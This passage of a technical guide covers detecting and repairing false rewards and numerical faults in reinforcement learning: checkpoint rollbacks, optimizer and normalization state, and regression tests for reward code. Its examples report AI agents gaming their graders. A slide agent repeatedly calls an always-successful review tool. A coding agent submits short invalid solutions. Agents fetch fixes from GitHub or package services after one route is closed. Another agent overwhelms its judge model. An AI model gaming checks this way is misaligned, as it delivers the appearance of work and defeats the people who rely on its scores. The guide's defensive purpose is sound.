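If the investigation takes 6 hours, regenerating the stored episodes takes 12 hours, and no other jobs can run during the pause, pausing is worthwhile once p exceeds one third. If other jobs recover 80% of the value lost by pausing, that threshold falls to about 7%. A program that keeps only its last few checkpoints makes D much larger, because it may delete the only clean one. Protecting old checkpoints from deletion at the first sign of a rise requires only extra storage.

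False rewards harm the model even when training does not collapse. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a model trained on 3,500 randomly chosen tasks from a collection that included faulty graders. This model scored clearly lower on average than the paper's main model.

### Reward faults and ordinary divergence

A run can also collapse because the network diverges, in which case repairing the reward code won't help. *LEGO-RL* (2026) documents a collapsed run of a coding agent in which training reward fell from 0.351 to 0.050 over 29 logged steps and reward on held-out tasks fell from 0.230 to 0.014. Task setup failures affected at most 1.6% of attempts in the later steps, too few to explain the collapse. An engineer stopped the run by hand eight steps after a measure of agreement between the generating and training software fell below 0.95.

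An exploit normally starts with reward and accuracy diverging. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. But false rewards can also end in a general collapse, so the engineer should look at what happened before the collapse.

Misdiagnosing a fault can waste a lot of work. According to *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), the coding model's developers first blamed frequent training crashes on the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort tuning it. An audit then found that the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent runs its commands, had failed in about 16% of early attempts. Wrong environment variables had in effect flipped the reward on 6% to 7% of samples. After repairs, the sandbox error rate fell below 2% and collapses became about ten times rarer. The comparison spans two versions of the model, so other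 changes may have contributed.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites work in which random errors in up to 15% of rewards did little harm to training. The KAT-Coder faults may have done more harm because they were not independent. In the worst cases, one sandbox error left the agent with empty observations for about 40 steps. An overall error rate is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to halt training.

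Finding where the first NaN appeared helps locate the fault. In the forum post *Isaacgym preview 4 actor root state returns nans with isaacgymenvs-style task*, a user dropped a simulated cylinder onto a plane. The program raised its error in the policy network, but the NaNs had first appeared in the position and velocity that the simulator returned. With MrDracoG's robot, the simulator worked but received invalid actions. Recording the first non-finite value in the simulator state, reward, advantages, gradients and weights can distinguish these cases.

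If the fault first appears in the network, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests inspecting the parameters of the action distribution when the policy loss is NaN. When the value loss explodes, it suggests plotting the returns and value targets, which can help trace the problem to the reward code.

### Capturing the failing state

mihai.anca13's robot arm showed that replaying the recorded actions may not reproduce a NaN, so the program should save the simulator's state before the failure. mjlab's NaN guard does this with a rolling buffer of the last 100 states. At the first NaN or infinity it writes the buffer to disk for up to five affected environments, together with the physics model. A viewer then lets the engineer move through the steps one at a time. With a time step of 5 milliseconds, 100 states cover half a second, which is enough to see a collision but not a slow gain in energy.

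Since the guard doesn't detect the walker's faults, the engineer would have to write the buffer when the range check fires, and store the action, distance and energy with it. The saved state contains positions and velocities, and actuator activations if the model has them. mjlab's list of saved values doesn't include the solver's warm start, a value from the previous step that speeds up the next calculation, so a replay may differ slightly from the original. Starting the replay 20 or 50 steps before the fault gives the solver time to settle but also allows some divergence, so trying several starting points is worthwhile.

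The guard stops after its first report, and the state it flagged may be a harmless accident. The engineer therefore also needs examples from later in the run, taken from the highest-scoring episodes, because these show what the policy has learned.

### Repairing the formula and testing the repair

In the walker's case, the captured state points to the division. Returning 0 whenever energy is 0 would remove states A and B but leave C. A better repair charges for energy instead of dividing by it:

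```python
reward = distance - price * energy
```

With a penalty weight of 1, genuine walking earns a reward of 0.05 per step, state A earns 0, and states B and C earn about 0.001. The new formula has no division or cap. The weight has to stay below 2, or genuine walking would earn no more than standing still. The formula also gives a fast gait more reward than a slow, very efficient one, so the engineer has to decide whether that suits the task.

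The captured distance and energy then become a regression test, which runs whenever someone changes the reward code. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) fuzzed graders for mathematics, tool calls and code. It found that wrongly rewarded answers form structured regions, so the test should also cover values near the captured one:

```python
def test_useless_steps_earn_less_than_walking():
    honest = reward(np.float64(0.1), np.float64(0.05))
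    for distance in np.array([0.0, 0.001]):
        for energy in np.array([0.0, 1e-9, 1e-6, 1e-3]):
            assert reward(distance, energy) < honest
```

The original formula fails this test, as do a version that adds 10⁻⁸ to the denominator and one that returns 0 only when the energy is exactly 0. A NaN reward also fails, because the comparison is false. The inputs are NumPy floats, as they are in training.

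A repair can also reject good behaviour. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, describes an agent that exploited its grader during reinforcement learning by overwhelming the model that judged its output. The developers fixed this by adding a style check. They also tested the grader on known correct actions, changing some in ways that should make no difference and others in ways that should make them wrong. The equivalent for the walker is a set of recorded gaits whose scores must still rank them from worst to best after the repair.

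Zarov and colleagues also recommend testing whole trivial policies, such as ones that always fail or always give the same answer, which should all score about zero. For the walker, these could be a policy that keeps the motors off and one that sends the same command at every step.

### What a rollback has to restore

False rewards can change more than the policy's weights, so a program that restores only the weights may start learning the fault again or hardly learn at all.

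Optimizer state is one example. Adam, a common method for updating a network, divides each step by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. In its usual form,

new average = 0.999 × old average + 0.001 × latest squared gradient

One NaN gradient permanently turns the optimizer's running average of squared gradients into NaN. A finite gradient 1,000 times the normal size raises the average about a thousandfold, which makes the next steps about 32 times too small. Steps stay below half their normal size for about 5,800 updates. Limiting the size of gradients prevents these small steps but doesn't stop a NaN from corrupting the average.

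Many programs also divide rewards by their running standard deviation. Suppose a million valid rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and then a near-zero denominator produces a reward of a million. The standard deviation jumps to about 1,000, so the policy receives valid rewards at a thousandth of their normal size. After another 99 million valid rewards, the standard deviation is still about 100. A single NaN is worse, and a user in the forum thread *NaNs in reward fields in `results` dict* warns that it will corrupt all later metric calculations.

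The value function spreads a false reward to earlier states. With a discount of 0.99, a false reward of 10 per step for standing still is worth 1,000 in total, compared with 200 for walking. Once the network has learned this, the value of a state 69 steps before the walker stops rises by half of the excess. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), one simulated ant trained without the paper's safeguard predicted a return far above anything achievable while its true performance collapsed. A range check on predicted values could catch this. KAT-Coder's value network may receive the final reward as an input during training as well as learn from it, so a false reward could affect it in both ways.

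Some methods keep old steps and train on them repeatedly. If the program stored distance and energy, it can recalculate the rewards with the repaired formula. Otherwise it has to delete every step from the affected period.

A fault can also affect which tasks the program chooses. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts training tasks by whether the model has ever solved them, and a solved task never returns to the unsolved group, so one false success would misplace a task permanently. Zarov and colleagues more often sampled environments whose scores were changing quickly, so an exploit that raises an environment's scores could lead to more training on that environment. Checkpoints should therefore save all of this state at the same moment.

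### Choosing the checkpoint

Sanitizers usually first detect a fault after the model has begun exploiting it. In the rising example, a check on 1% of steps would typically first fire around update 110, after about 100 faulty steps. A check for division by zero would miss the whole rise if it came from state C. Reward errors can also persist across runs. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a non-numerical error in the reward function's input that went unnoticed across three models.

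To estimate when the policy began to learn the fault, the engineer can run the repaired formula on the stored distances and energies of the whole run and find the first lasting gap between the old and new rewards. If the records don't include those inputs, a change in behaviour may help date the start. In *SWE-World* (2026), a coding agent learned to submit short, invalid solutions that an imprecise reward model accepted, and the length of its attempts collapsed after step 20.

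Training reward is a bad guide to which checkpoint to restore. In *Learning to Present* (2026), an agent trained to make slides learned to call a review tool that always reported success. At checkpoint 1,000 it called the tool on all 35 turns and made no slides, although the average reward had risen during training. The full collapse began at step 500, but at checkpoint 300 the agent already took only two useful actions before spending its other 33 turns calling the tool. Restoring the last checkpoint before the full collapse would therefore have brought back an agent that already used the exploit.

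*BuggyMLE* (2026) instead selected the checkpoint with the best score on held-out tasks. In one run, that checkpoint came before a late collapse. For the walker, the score has to come from the repaired formula or from something independent, such as the distance covered in a full episode. The engineer can then run the candidate policy for 10,000 episodes. If none contains the fault, it probably occurs in fewer than 3 of every 10,000 episodes.

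The best-documented rollbacks come from Zhang and colleagues, who trained a language model on office and other tasks. The grader relied partly on another language model and penalized invalid tool calls too little. At step 93, one attempt received the full reward of 1 although the program had rejected 90 tool calls in 144 turns. By step 95, every attempt at an office task used for training contained rejected calls.

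| Collapse or decline at step | Restarted from step | New measure |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | 70 | subtract 0.1 for each format error, with a minimum reward of zero |
| 146 | 130 | halve the response budget and cut the turn limit from 150 to 50 |
| 187 | 170 | end the attempt with zero reward at the first malformed call |

Training then remained stable until step 270. The three rollbacks discarded 60 of the 330 steps the team ran, or 18%. The paper's figures imply about 8,580 GPU hours of training, including restarted work. If that total covers all 330 steps, and each step used about the same amount of GPU time, the discarded steps used roughly 1,560 GPU hours. Each restart combined an older checkpoint with a new measure, so it's unclear from the results whether the earlier repairs failed because they were too weak or because their checkpoints had already learned the habit.

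These rollbacks were due to false rewards, not faulty arithmetic. No published account from 2025 or 2026 appears to describe a team rolling back a run because of non-finite rewards.

### Exploits that move after a repair

Zarov and colleagues found that agents often switched to another exploit route after one was closed. In the OpenSWE tasks, agents switched from the version history to GitHub. In an audit of 66 sessions, the 24 that used GitHub earned about 87% of the total reward. In a related set of tasks, 11 of the 19 perfect scores came from network fetches.

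Their advice is to "close the property, not the symptom." Here, the property was that an agent must not be able to obtain the fix from anywhere. The team therefore made later versions unreachable in the project's history and restricted which addresses an agent could contact. Blocking GitHub alone would not have been enough, because a public Go package service also supplied later versions of the same projects.

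Only walking should earn the walker a high reward. Penalizing energy use comes closer to ensuring this than a test for zero, but the walker might still earn a high reward by diving forward. If it falls forward 0.3 metres over three steps with its motors off, it earns 0.1 per step, twice as much as by walking. Ending the episode when the walker falls removes most of that gain, because a walker that stays upright keeps earning reward.

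After the restart, the program can keep calculating the old reward without training on it, and track the gap between the old and new rewards. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tracked a similar gap between the rewards from an insecure and a secure grader. For the walker, a growing gap would mean the policy is visiting the old faulty states again. The gap would not reveal a new exploit such as the dive, so the engineer also has to watch recordings of the highest-scoring episodes.

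A single clean restart is weak evidence that the repair worked. *SimHack* (2026) collected 325 training runs on coding tasks and found that the start of an exploit depends on chance, the training settings and the model's initial tendency to exploit. *Checking the Checkers* lists a study in which 5 of 10 runs collapsed under the same faulty grader. At that rate, a restart with no repair would look clean half the time, and it would take five clean restarts to reduce that chance to about 3%. Few projects have the budget for five full runs, so the regression tests and the rescan of old records have to provide most of the evidence.
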